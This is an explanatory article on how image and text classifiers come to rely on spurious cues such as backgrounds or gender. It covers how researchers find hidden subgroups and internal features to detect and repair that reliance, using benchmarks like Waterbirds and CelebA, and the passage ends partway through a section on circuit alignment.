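# Using internal features to anticipate and repair reliance on spurious cues

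## What is a spurious cue, and how do classifiers come to rely on one?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might sort bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, or online comments into toxic and harmless. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Usually more than one property of the examples predicts the label. In bird photographs, the shape of the bill predicts the kind of bird, but so does a lake in the background. A spurious cue is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but that the task is not meant to depend on. A core feature is a property that the task is meant to depend on, and it keeps predicting the label when the data change.

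Spurious cues occur in ordinary datasets. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give several examples from earlier work. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most pictures of butterflies also show flowers, and most pictures of the tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding it. Networks meant to detect pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals left in the frame of their chest X-rays. Such a network can score well as long as the X-rays come from the same hospitals. Researchers would like to find this reliance inside the network before the cue fails, and remove it there.

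A spurious cue fails under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, distinguish two forms. In a subpopulation shift, the same kinds of examples appear in different proportions, so a rare combination of label and cue becomes common. In a domain shift, the data come from a new source, as when a network trained on tissue slides from three hospitals is applied to slides from a fourth.

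A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces is the network's representation of the input at that layer. The last layer is usually linear. For each class, it multiplies each number in the final representation by a weight and adds the products to get a score, and the network picks the class with the highest score. So we can look for a spurious cue in two places, by checking whether the representation encodes it and how much weight the last layer gives it.

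### A worked example: Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the dataset that most of this research uses. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put about 95% of waterbirds on water and about 95% of landbirds on land. A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious cue, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The counts below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on a training method for such data.

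| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy if only the background counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

Suppose a classifier answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water and "landbird" otherwise. It gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%, but gets every image in two of the four groups wrong. On the test set, where each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, it gets exactly half right. Published averages can hide this drop, because Sagawa and colleagues weight the test groups by their share of the training set, and many later papers do the same. With that weighting, the classifier still scores 95% on the test set. The usual remedy is to also report worst-group accuracy,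 the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, which is 0% in this case.

Real networks fall somewhere between this background classifier and one that recognises the birds themselves. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a common image network already trained on other pictures, and trained it further on Waterbirds with the standard method of minimising average loss over the training set. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. It made no errors on the training images in any group, so it had fitted the 240 exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to the background classifier's results.

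These figures vary considerably with the experimental set-up. Li and colleagues trained their networks from scratch and selected among them without using information about the shift they would face at test time. Standard training gave 88.8% accuracy on ordinary data and 32.2% on the worst group. A worst-group figure therefore means little unless we know how the network was pretrained, if at all, and how it was selected.

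### Why standard training settles on the easy cue

The average loss alone does not explain this. A rule based on the bird would be right on all 4,795 training images and the background rule on only 4,555, so perfectly minimising the loss should favour the bird. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarises earlier findings as showing that which feature a network uses depends jointly on how reliably the feature predicts the label and how easily the network can compute it from the input.

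*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the best-known demonstration. It used images made of two halves, with a handwritten zero or one on top and a photograph of a car or a truck below. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label. The researchers trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images, then shuffled each half across images in turn. Shuffling the digits made the networks' scores unrelated to the label, while shuffling the vehicles left the scores essentially unchanged. The networks had ignored the vehicles, even though one of the four reached 95.4% when given only that half.

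This tendency to settle on the simplest predictive feature is called simplicity bias, and it can lower accuracy even without distribution shift. Shah and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data with one simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy alone and several complicated features that each allowed 100%. The networks used the simple feature and stopped at about 95%, even after an extensive search over training settings.

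Kirichenko and colleagues later studied two-part images of this type again. When the digit agreed perfectly with the label in training, they too found 0% worst-group accuracy. They then fitted a new linear classifier to the trained network's representation, using data in which the two halves varied independently. The new classifier identified the bottom half with high accuracy when that half showed a harder pair of digits or an item of clothing. For cars and trucks, it worked well only if the network's original training data had contained some exceptions to the match between digit and label, though 1% was enough. A network's representation can therefore contain a core feature that its output doesn't use, which is much of the reason to hope that repair is possible.

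Training gets stuck partly because of the shape of the loss. With the usual logistic loss, the gradient from an example, which determines how much it changes the weights, is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where the margin m is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. This factor is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and below 0.01 once m reaches 5. Once the background gives most images a large margin, the network learns almost nothing more about birds from those images. Li and colleagues found in a text classifier that the gradient from majority examples quickly vanished, while the gradient from minority examples began high and then decayed too. On their account, the network ends up overfitting the few exceptions, which is consistent with the perfect training scores on Waterbirds.

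A toy model shows what decides the race. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) considers a linear classifier with two inputs, a core feature of strength β_c that always matches the label and a cue of strength β_s that matches it with probability α. The cue has the upper hand when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

If both weights start at zero, the two sides of the inequality are proportional to how fast each weight grows at first. At α = 0.95, an agreement similar to that in Waterbirds, the cue needs to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature for its weight to grow faster. Because β_s can't be read from a photograph, the inequality is more useful for explaining reliance on a cue than for predicting it.

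LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a nonlinear network can learn a spurious cue before the true rule. In their setting, the true label depends on whether two input coordinates agree, so neither reveals it alone, while a third coordinate usually matches the label directly. A two-layer network trained by ordinary gradient descent learns the third coordinate first, exponentially fast, and this holds back its learning of the true rule. Accuracy tends to 1 on the majority of examples, where the cue matches the label, and to 0 on the minority, where it doesn't, even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the true rule if the cue were absent. The theorem requires the minority's share of the data to shrink towards zero as the inputs grow longer. When the share is constant, their preliminary evidence suggests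 that the network eventually learns the true rule but keeps the cue in a separate set of neurons, which would make the cue easier to remove.

More data can help, up to a point. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs L bits to write down, once, plus D excess bits per example for the labels it predicts badly, so its total for N examples is L + N·D. A simple cue has a small L and a core feature a small D, and the core feature becomes the cheaper choice once

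N > (L_core − L_cue) / (D_cue − D_core).

In their experiments with coloured digits, trained networks switched features in the order this account predicts. Even larger datasets could make it worthwhile to learn complicated cues specific to the training environments, so increasing N does not by itself solve the problem. If the cue and the core feature agree on every training example, then D_cue equals D_core, the right-hand side has no finite value, and the network learns the simpler rule however much data one collects. The choice of optimiser can also increase or reduce reliance on the cue. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that plain gradient descent did better than a newer method called Muon when the cue was faint and worse when it was strong.

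### Four other benchmarks

In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. About 2% of the men are blond, against 24% of the women, so gender predicts the label much more reliably for men than for women. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. The spurious cue is the presence of *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*, because crowdworkers tended to write contradictions by adding a negation. About 76% of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions, against 30% of the rest.

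CivilComments consists of online comments to classify as toxic or not, and the cue is the mention of a group such as Muslims, women or Black people. Bias in Bios (2019) consists of biographies to classify by profession, and the cue is gender. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses a harder version of Bias in Bios, limited to professors and nurses. Its training set contains only male professors and female nurses. Such a set is called ambiguous because the cue and the core feature always agree. Testing the classifier on a balanced set, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, shows whether it learned the cue or the core feature.

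### Features inside the network

Worst-group accuracy shows reliance through a classifier's outputs, but measuring it requires examples from the worst group. The alternative is to look inside the network for a feature, which is a single unit, a channel or a direction in a representation that responds to some property of the input, such as water in a picture or female pronouns in a biography. Finding such a feature does not show that the network uses it. A network relies on a cue if its output changes when the cue, or the feature that carries it, changes and everything else stays fixed.

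Ablation tests this directly. One sets the feature's activation a to zero, or to its average over many inputs, runs the rest of the network again and records the change in some output m, say the score for "nurse":

effect = m(with a set to 0) − m(as it was).

A network may have many thousands of features, and measuring each one's effect in a separate run takes a lot of compute. Attribution estimates all the effects together from the gradient, as −a · ∂m/∂a, where a is the feature's value and m is the output. This assumes that the output changes linearly with the feature, which is exactly true for the scores of the last linear layer but only an approximation in earlier layers. Marks and colleagues found that it underestimated effects in the earliest layers. They used a version that takes more compute, adding up gradients at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

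Single units are often a poor place to look, because one unit may respond to several unrelated properties. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that tries to pull these properties apart. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + fₙ(x)vₙ + b + ε(x).

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, one entry in a learned dictionary. fᵢ(x) is how strongly that entry is active on this input, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the reconstruction error. Training penalises both the error and the total activation, so only a few of the fᵢ differ from zero for any one input. The dictionary is large. Marks and colleagues, for example, used 64 times as many entries as x has dimensions. A person can look at the texts that activate an entry most strongly and guess what it represents. In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders, the error term accounted for 1% to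 15% of the variance, and inspecting the entries would miss a cue represented only in that term.

### Three levels of access to disambiguating data

Methods for finding and removing a spurious cue differ most in the disambiguating data they require besides the original training set. Disambiguating data are examples in which the spurious cue and the core feature point to different labels.

Many methods have such examples with correct labels. Waterbirds has 240 of them in its training set and 599 among the 1,199 images in its validation set, which its makers deliberately balanced. Some methods also need group labels, which record the background of each image. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that virtually all methods in the field use group-labelled data to tune their settings, even those that do not train on it.

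Disambiguating data is less useful without labels. For example, a hospital may have X-rays from a new machine but no radiologist's readings of them yet. The hospital can tell from these X-rays that two rules that agreed on the old images now give different answers, but not which rule is right.

Sometimes all the available data are ambiguous, so a classifier that relies on gender and one that relies on profession make the same predictions on every example. The data then cannot determine which classifier training should produce. A game-playing agent's rewards can be ambiguous in the same way, and the resulting failure is called goal misgeneralization. Marks and colleagues deliberately worked without disambiguating data. To choose which features to remove from their biography classifier, they looked at general web text and used no further biographies, labelled or unlabelled. The people reading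 the features supplied the knowledge that gender was the wrong cue.

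## Can hidden subgroups be recovered from a network's own representations?

Waterbirds labels the background of every image, but most datasets have no comparable labels. A hospital's archive may hold a few hundred X-rays in which the usual cue is missing, with no record of which ones they are. Several methods try to find such examples from a trained network's representations or mistakes. On the standard benchmarks, the groups they find are good enough to make retraining worthwhile. But the groups often include examples that don't belong, and the methods work only if the data contains examples that break the usual pattern.

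### Clustering each class

Classifiers for collapsed lung do worse on patients without a chest drain. Because the drain is the treatment, these are the patients for whom the diagnosis matters most. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, proposed a method called GEORGE for finding unlabelled subgroups like this one:

1. Train a network in the standard way, using only the class labels.
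2. Take each training image's representation just before the last layer and compress it to a few dimensions.
3. Cluster each class separately. A score for how well separated the clusters are sets their number. Ordinary clustering tended to miss small groups, so the method also tries finer clusters and discards the spurious ones.
4. Train a second network with the clusters as groups, minimising the loss on whichever group is doing worst. This training method, group distributionally robust optimisation, comes from Sagawa and colleagues.

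If a network is more accurate on one subgroup of a class than on another, its representations of the two subgroups must differ. Suppose it recognises 95% of waterbirds on water but only 60% of waterbirds on land. Its answer depends only on the representation, so the region of representation space it classifies as waterbirds contains 95% of the first group and 60% of the second. In general, the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions is at least as large as the gap in accuracy. This guarantees some separation, but not that a clustering algorithm will find it.

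In every run on Waterbirds, one cluster contained at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, with a precision of at least 19%. A cluster that barely met both figures would hold 51 of the 56 waterbirds on land and more than 200 waterbirds on water. Even so, retraining on the clusters raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%. The clusters also helped reveal the problem before retraining, when the network's accuracy was 97.3% on average and 76.8% on its worst cluster. The worst-cluster figure is closer to the true worst-group accuracy but still 13 points too high.

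On CelebA, clustering the classifier's own representations gave a precision of only 14% for the cluster that best matched blond men. Clustering representations from a large network pretrained on other images raised precision to 93% and worst-group accuracy after retraining from 53.7% to 87.3%. The classifier's own representations were therefore poorly suited to identifying gender, though they worked better than the pretrained network's on the other datasets tested.

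In one of those datasets, made up of photographs of skin lesions, the clustering found a subgroup that the researchers had not defined in advance. In 70% of runs, it further split the benign lesions photographed without a coloured patch. In one of the new clusters, at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The classifier did markedly worse on the biopsied lesions, but retraining on the clusters did not help there.

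### Adding labels and predictions

GEORGE's clustering ignores whether the network got an example right. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, put that information into the clustering itself. They look for slices, a common name for subsets whose members share some attribute. Their method assumes that each example belongs to one of several slices, and that each slice j has a share pⱼ of the data, a bell-shaped distribution of representations z with mean μⱼ and covariance Cⱼ, and its own frequencies of labels y and predictions ŷ. It fits these quantities by maximising the sum, over a validation set, of

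log Σⱼ pⱼ · N(z | μⱼ, Cⱼ) · Pⱼ(y)^γ · Pⱼ(ŷ)^γ.

The setting γ controls how much weight the labels and predictions get. Raising it favours slices whose members share the same mistake over slices whose members look alike. To describe each slice, Domino then subtracts the class average from the slice's average representation and finds the phrase that best matches the result. It can compare slices with phrases because z normally comes from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and not from the classifier under study.

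Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases they built from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, each with a classifier that did worse on a known slice of the data. Domino identified the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

Two of their comparisons matter more for spurious cues than the overall score. For trained classifiers on photographs, CLIP's representations gave much better slices than the classifier's own, but the gap was far smaller when the slice came from a spurious correlation. This makes sense, since a network that relies on a cue has to encode it. On those same correlation slices, a plain table of labels against predictions did better than Domino's mixture model. If the network fails because a cue is missing, sorting the examples by type of error may be enough.

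### Errors as a stand-in for the minority group

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) had already introduced a method that relies only on a network's errors. It trains a network for a limited number of passes, collects the training examples that network gets wrong, and trains a second network on data that repeats those examples many times. The first network's training has to stop early because a fully trained network can fit every Waterbirds training image, leaving no errors to collect.

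The table compares the inferred groups with the true ones. Precision is the share of the inferred group that belongs to the true group, and recall is the share of the true group that the method found. Every run of GEORGE reached at least the figures shown.

| Inferred group | True group | Share before selection | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE cluster | Waterbirds on land | 5% of waterbirds | 19% | 91% |
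| GEORGE cluster | Landbirds on water | 5% of landbirds | 33% | 93% |
| GEORGE cluster | Blond men | 6% of blond people | 14% | 88% |
| GEORGE cluster, outside representation | Blond men | 6% of blond people | 93% | 68% |
| Just Train Twice errors | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% of all images | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| Just Train Twice errors | Blond men | 0.9% of all images | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| Just Train Twice errors | Neutral MultiNLI pairs with a negation | 1.0% of all pairs | 2.2% | 67.1% |

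About half of the Waterbirds errors are waterbirds on water, where the cue points to the right answer, judging by the enrichment figures that Liu and colleagues give for each group. This is probably because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training set. Roughly a quarter of the misclassified waterbirds are on land, so the errors on waterbirds are about as pure as GEORGE's cluster.

The impurity does less harm than one might expect. The second network reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 72.6% for standard training. Replacing each selected image with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, while removing the waterbirds on water lowered it by 6 points. So the gain depends on the mix of groups and hardly at all on which images represent them. Part of the gain comes from correcting the shortage of waterbirds.

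A more serious problem is choosing when to stop training the first network and how many times to repeat the images it misclassifies. Liu and colleagues chose these settings using validation images with group labels. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both below standard training. Group labels for 119 validation images were enough to avoid this on Waterbirds, but labeling them requires already knowing that the background is the cue.

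### Distance from the class centre

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, try to do without group labels altogether, using the way examples scatter in representation space. For each class they compute the average representation, or centre. They then compare an example's distance to its own centre with its distance to the nearest other centre:

d(x) = ‖x − C_own‖² − ‖x − C_other‖².

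An example goes into the minority group if d is positive. A classifier that chooses the nearest centre would get exactly these examples wrong, so this method also infers groups from errors.

A toy model shows when the split works. Let the label y and the cue a each be +1 or −1, let them agree with probability ρ, and let an example's representation consist of B·a, y and some noise. B is then the strength of the cue relative to the core feature. Substituting the class centres gives

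d(x) = −4[1 + (2ρ − 1)B²·a·y].

Examples in which cue and label agree always have a negative d. Those in which they disagree have a positive d only if (2ρ − 1)B² > 1, which at ρ = 0.95 means a B above about 1.05. With a weaker cue, every example has a negative d, so there is no second group. The researchers acknowledge this limit.

To repair the classifier, they average the centres of the two groups with equal weight, which estimates where the class would lie if the cue and the label were unrelated. They learn a scale and a shift for each channel that move examples towards this point, then retrain the last layer on equal numbers from both groups. This takes seconds once the representations have been computed. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.1% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 84.3% on CelebA and from 31.2% to 70.2% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. When they filled the two Waterbirds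 groups with random examples instead, worst-group accuracy reached only 74.0%, so most of the gain comes from the grouping.

However, the researchers learned the transformation from validation data. On Waterbirds, exceptions make up half of the standard validation set but only 5% of the training set. The method doesn't need labels for the exceptions, but it may have had far more of them to learn from than an ordinary dataset would contain.

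### From groups of images to concepts

A cluster of misclassified images doesn't show which cue misled the classifier. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for the cue as a direction in the classifier's representation. Their method, developed at the University of Hamburg, leaves the classifier frozen and uses a held-out set with only class labels.

For each class, the researchers take the images that the network assigns to it, cut them into patches and record the activations of a late layer. They approximate the activation matrix A as a product UWᵀ, where U and W have no negative entries. Each column of W is a concept, and U records how strongly each patch expresses it. Because concepts can only be added together, they tend to correspond to recognisable parts of a picture. On Waterbirds, with ten concepts per class, the researchers consistently found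 one whose strongest patches were mostly background.

They rank the concepts using the network's errors. For each misclassified image, they move the activations a short way in the direction that reduces the loss, then check which concepts have switched on or off. For example, if the network classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, the bird's bill and feet are already visible, so adding water would reduce the loss most. A concept scores highly for a class if the step tends to add the concept to images the network wrongly excluded from the class and remove it from images the network wrongly included.

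The researchers then subtracted the high-scoring concepts from the representation, without retraining. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 45.9% to 63.8%, while subtracting the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. On CelebA it rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but random subtraction averaged 45.4% and varied so much between runs that the comparison is weak evidence. The CelebA concepts mostly showed hair, lips and eyes, and none tracked gender closely. A patch may be too small to capture gender as a single concept.

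Subtraction did not help on coloured digits. In networks trained on digits with no link between colour and label, where there was nothing to repair, the method still flagged one or two concepts on average. Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on the held-out set.

### How often the slices match the true groups

Published recovery rates for the same method disagree widely. The usual measure, precision at 10, takes the discovered slice that best matches each true group and gives the fraction of its ten most typical members that belong to that group. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.53 for Domino and 0.34 for GEORGE on a standard network. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set because background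 and label are unrelated in the standard validation set. This probably explains part of the difference, and it is closer to the situation of someone who doesn't know the cue.

Even the score of 0.53 overstates how well hidden groups were recovered, because it counts only ten images. Of all the images in the matched slice, only 5% for Domino and 15% for GEORGE belonged to the true group. Konforti and colleagues' own method reached about 70% or more on this stricter measure, but it requires a network trained on annotated concepts, which on Waterbirds included the background. Results also depend on the dataset. On NICO++, a collection of photographs in which objects tend to appear in particular settings, Zhang and colleagues found Domino's precision at 10 was only 0.24 to 0.27.

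### What people conclude from a slice

Someone still has to look at a slice and work out what its members have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people get this right by showing 15 computer science students slices from a network that detects everyday objects in photographs. Some slices came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the network's errors. For each slice, the students described a kind of image they thought the network did badly on. The researchers then gathered images that fitted the description and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below the average for that object.

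Among the 136 descriptions that could be checked, 73% of those for Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. All three students who saw a slice gave equivalent descriptions for just 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

Slices that looked coherent were no more likely to lead to a correct description than slices in general. When at least 15 of the 20 images shown fitted what the student had written, the description was correct 60% of the time, against 61% for all slices from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest this may be because the algorithms look for errors, so they can pick out the few failures from a kind of image that the network usually handles well. A slice full of snowy stop signs would then suggest a problem with snow that doesn't exist. The method therefore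 has to include checking each description against new images, which again requires images in which the suspected failure can occur.

### When there are no exceptions

All of these ways of inferring groups fail if cue and label agree in every available example. In the biographies used by Marks and colleagues, every nurse in the training set is a woman, so clustering the nurses might find groups such as midwives and school nurses, but not a group of men. A network that relies on gender also makes no errors on this set that would expose the cue. In the toy model behind *Let Samples Speak*, setting ρ = 1 leaves the minority group empty, and the method skips any class where that happens.

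Named concepts depend less on exceptions. Vitry and colleagues use errors to rank their concepts, but not in the factorisation that produces them. A person who sees that one of the "landbird" concepts consists of bamboo can suspect the background without having seen a landbird on water. Zhang and colleagues ask a language model to list likely causes of failure, such as a bicycle being photographed at night, from a description of the task. But their method keeps a suggestion only if errors increase as images fit it better, and they warn that statistics may miss failures that are rare in the data.

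A recognisable concept is also weaker evidence than a measured failure, since a network can encode bamboo without relying on it. Vitry and colleagues' training sets all contained some exceptions, so their experiments don't show that a clean background concept would emerge without any. The biography classifier tests that case better because its training set had no exceptions, and people still picked out features related to gender.

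## Can internal reliance on a cue forecast accuracy under shift?

One can try to forecast whether a network will lose accuracy when a cue fails, which inputs it will get wrong, or how many points it will lose. Researchers have used internal measurements to find kinds of input that networks get wrong, and to rank networks by how well they perform under a shift. Internal measurements alone can't give the size of the loss, because it also depends on how often the cue fails in the new data. For example, finding a gender feature inside a biography classifier isn't enough to predict how much accuracy the classifier will lose on other biographies.

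### Ways to measure reliance

Ablation gives the most direct measurement, here in terms of accuracy on a set of labelled examples:

reliance = accuracy as it was − accuracy with the feature ablated.

Attribution works on the score for a single input. At the last linear layer, feature j adds wₖⱼφⱼ(x) to the score for class k, where φⱼ(x) is the feature's value and wₖⱼ is its weight. Its share of the attribution is

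|wₖⱼφⱼ(x)| / Σᵢ |wₖᵢφᵢ(x)|.

SHIFT, the method Marks and colleagues applied to biographies, also starts from estimated ablation effects. Other researchers have used attribution on an agent that plays the video game CoinRun.

With images, one can also leave the network alone and damage the part of the picture that shows the cue. Let m be a mask with values near 1 where the cue appears and near 0 elsewhere, and let z be random noise. The network then receives

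x + σ(z ⊙ m),

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and σ sets the strength of the noise. The drop in accuracy is the measure of reliance.

### A worked example with two cues

A small model shows what it takes to turn such a measurement into a forecast. Let the core feature and the spurious cue each be +1 or −1, and let the core feature always equal the label. The classifier answers with the sign of

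score = a·core + b·cue + noise,

where the noise is normally distributed with variance 1. If the cue agrees with the label, the classifier is right with probability Φ(a + b), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If the cue disagrees, the probability is Φ(a − b). When they agree in a fraction p of examples,

accuracy = p·Φ(a + b) + (1 − p)·Φ(a − b).

| Classifier | Cue's share of the weights, b/(a + b) | Accuracy at p = 0.95 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.1 |
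|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1.5 | 60% | 96% | 65% | 38% |
| The same with the cue removed | 0% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| a = 2, b = 3 | 60% | 96% | 58% | 24% |
| a = 1.75, b = 0 | 0% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Suppose p is 0.95 in the familiar data (data from the same source as the training set). Three of the classifiers then have the same accuracy, although one ignores the cue and the other two fail badly when it reverses. Measuring a and b would distinguish all three, but the cue's share alone would not separate the two that fail, since it is 60% for both.

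Removing the cue from the first classifier lowers accuracy on familiar data by 12 points. Ablation would measure this drop as reliance, but the loss under shift is larger, at 31 points when p = 0.5 and 58 points when p = 0.1. Removing the cue improves accuracy only if p falls below about 0.78.

Accuracy changes linearly with p. For the first classifier, every ten-point fall in agreement lowers accuracy by about seven points. The weights a and b determine the line, but predicting accuracy on new data also requires p. Records might provide it, as when a hospital knows how many of its collapsed-lung patients have chest drains. Unlabelled inputs are enough if someone can read both features inside the network and knows which is the core feature, because p is then the fraction of inputs on which the two agree.

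Even then, the forecast assumes that the core feature works as well as before. If a new scanner halves a to 0.5, the first classifier's accuracy at p = 0.5 is 57% instead of 65%, and we couldn't have predicted this by measuring the cue on the old images.

Accuracy is easiest to forecast when a network depends almost entirely on the cue, because it is then close to p. *Cluster Paths* (2025) describes a network trained on images with a coloured patch that predicted the class. Clusters of the network's activations closely followed the patch colour. When the researchers randomised the colour, accuracy fell to 54%, close to chance.

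### Adding noise to the cue

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, measured reliance in networks trained on ordinary photographs. They began with a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input, because the features of such networks are easier to visualise. For each class, they multiplied each feature's average activation by its weight in the last layer and kept the five features with the largest products. Crowdworkers looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly and judged whether the feature represented the class's object, a separate object or the background.

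The study covered 232 ImageNet classes with five features each, or 1,160 class-feature pairs. The workers judged 160 pairs spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For space bars, miniskirts and seat belts, they judged all five features spurious. Singla and Feizi then used the features' activation maps as masks to add noise to the corresponding regions of 65 images per pair.

A standard ResNet-50 classified drakes in these images with 95.4% accuracy when no noise was added. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This criterion is lenient because a class needs only one such pair of regions to meet it. Across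 all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions.

These results show reliance that doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy. The network classified every test image of ostriches and triumphal arches correctly, but when strong noise was added to the spurious regions, it recognised about 40% of the arches and almost none of the ostriches. However, the experiment didn't include drakes away from water, so it measured reliance but didn't test whether reliance forecasts accuracy under shift. The method also can't handle a cue such as gender, which has no particular place in the image.

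### Showing the cue without the object

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) objected that noise and masks make unrealistic pictures. Blacking out an object leaves its outline visible, and a mask large enough to hide the outline also hides much of the scene. They looked instead for real photographs that contain the cue but not the object. They called a spurious feature harmful if it alone was enough to make the network predict the class.

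To find candidates, they collected the contributions wₖⱼφⱼ(x) for every training image of a class and applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most across those images. The class score equals a constant plus one contribution from each component. For hummingbirds, one component tracked bird feeders, which appear in about 15% of the training images. One researcher reviewed ten components for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

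The researchers then ranked nine million other photographs by how strongly they activated a component. From the top of the ranking, they picked pictures of feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars and eucalyptus without koalas. Networks labelled them hummingbird, freight car and koala. In some cases, the feeder outweighed an object the network had learned to recognise, so that a bee on a feeder was labelled a hummingbird. Ordinary test accuracy reveals little of this problem, because the test set contains few feeders without hummingbirds. The method successfully forecast which inputs would cause errors, and the forecast also held for other networks. The components came from one adversarially trained network, but the same photographs misled standard ones.

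The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 such photographs for each of 100 classes. A network's score is its average AUC, the probability that it rates a real example of the class above a photograph showing only the cue. A network that ignores the cue would score 1. Higher accuracy on ImageNet doesn't guarantee less reliance on these cues. ConvNeXt-L, with 84.8% accuracy, scored 0.803, while ViT-B, with 81.1% accuracy, scored 0.850. Networks first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, in which some of the cues are classes of their own, scored about 0.89 to 0.92.

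The scores don't measure the error rate in everyday use. Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that at least two of four networks misclassified, so the dataset contains far more failures than a random sample of bird feeder photographs would.

### What an internal measure has to beat

If labelled disambiguating data are available, one can measure reliance from a network's outputs alone. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, selects examples that contain a cue but have a different label from the one it suggests. It then tests whether the classifier predicts the suggested label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue. Without such data, the simplest predictor of accuracy under shift is accuracy on familiar data. Other estimators use unlabelled inputs from the new setting. Average thresholded confidence sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar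 examples above it equals the network's accuracy on them. The share of new inputs above the same threshold is the forecast accuracy. Agreement-on-the-line estimates accuracy from how often pairs of networks give the same answer on familiar and on new inputs. An internal measure has to predict accuracy better than these methods or work when no new inputs are available.

In the two-cue model, a confidence estimate can overstate accuracy. For the classifier with a = 1 and b = 1.5, using the size of the score as confidence gives a forecast accuracy of 81% at p = 0.5 and 67% at p = 0.1, while the true accuracy is 65% and 38%. The forecast falls, but not far enough, because the classifier is often confident when the cue points to the wrong class.

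### Ranking networks by their circuits

The strongest result against these predictors comes from Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* They compare circuits, the small subnetworks that do most of the work for a particular class. Given two sources of training images, such as photographs and paintings, they extract a circuit for each class from each source. Sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the circuit for class i in one source and the circuit for class j in the other. Their Circuit Alignment Score is

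average of Sᵢᵢ − average of Sᵢⱼ over all i ≠ j.

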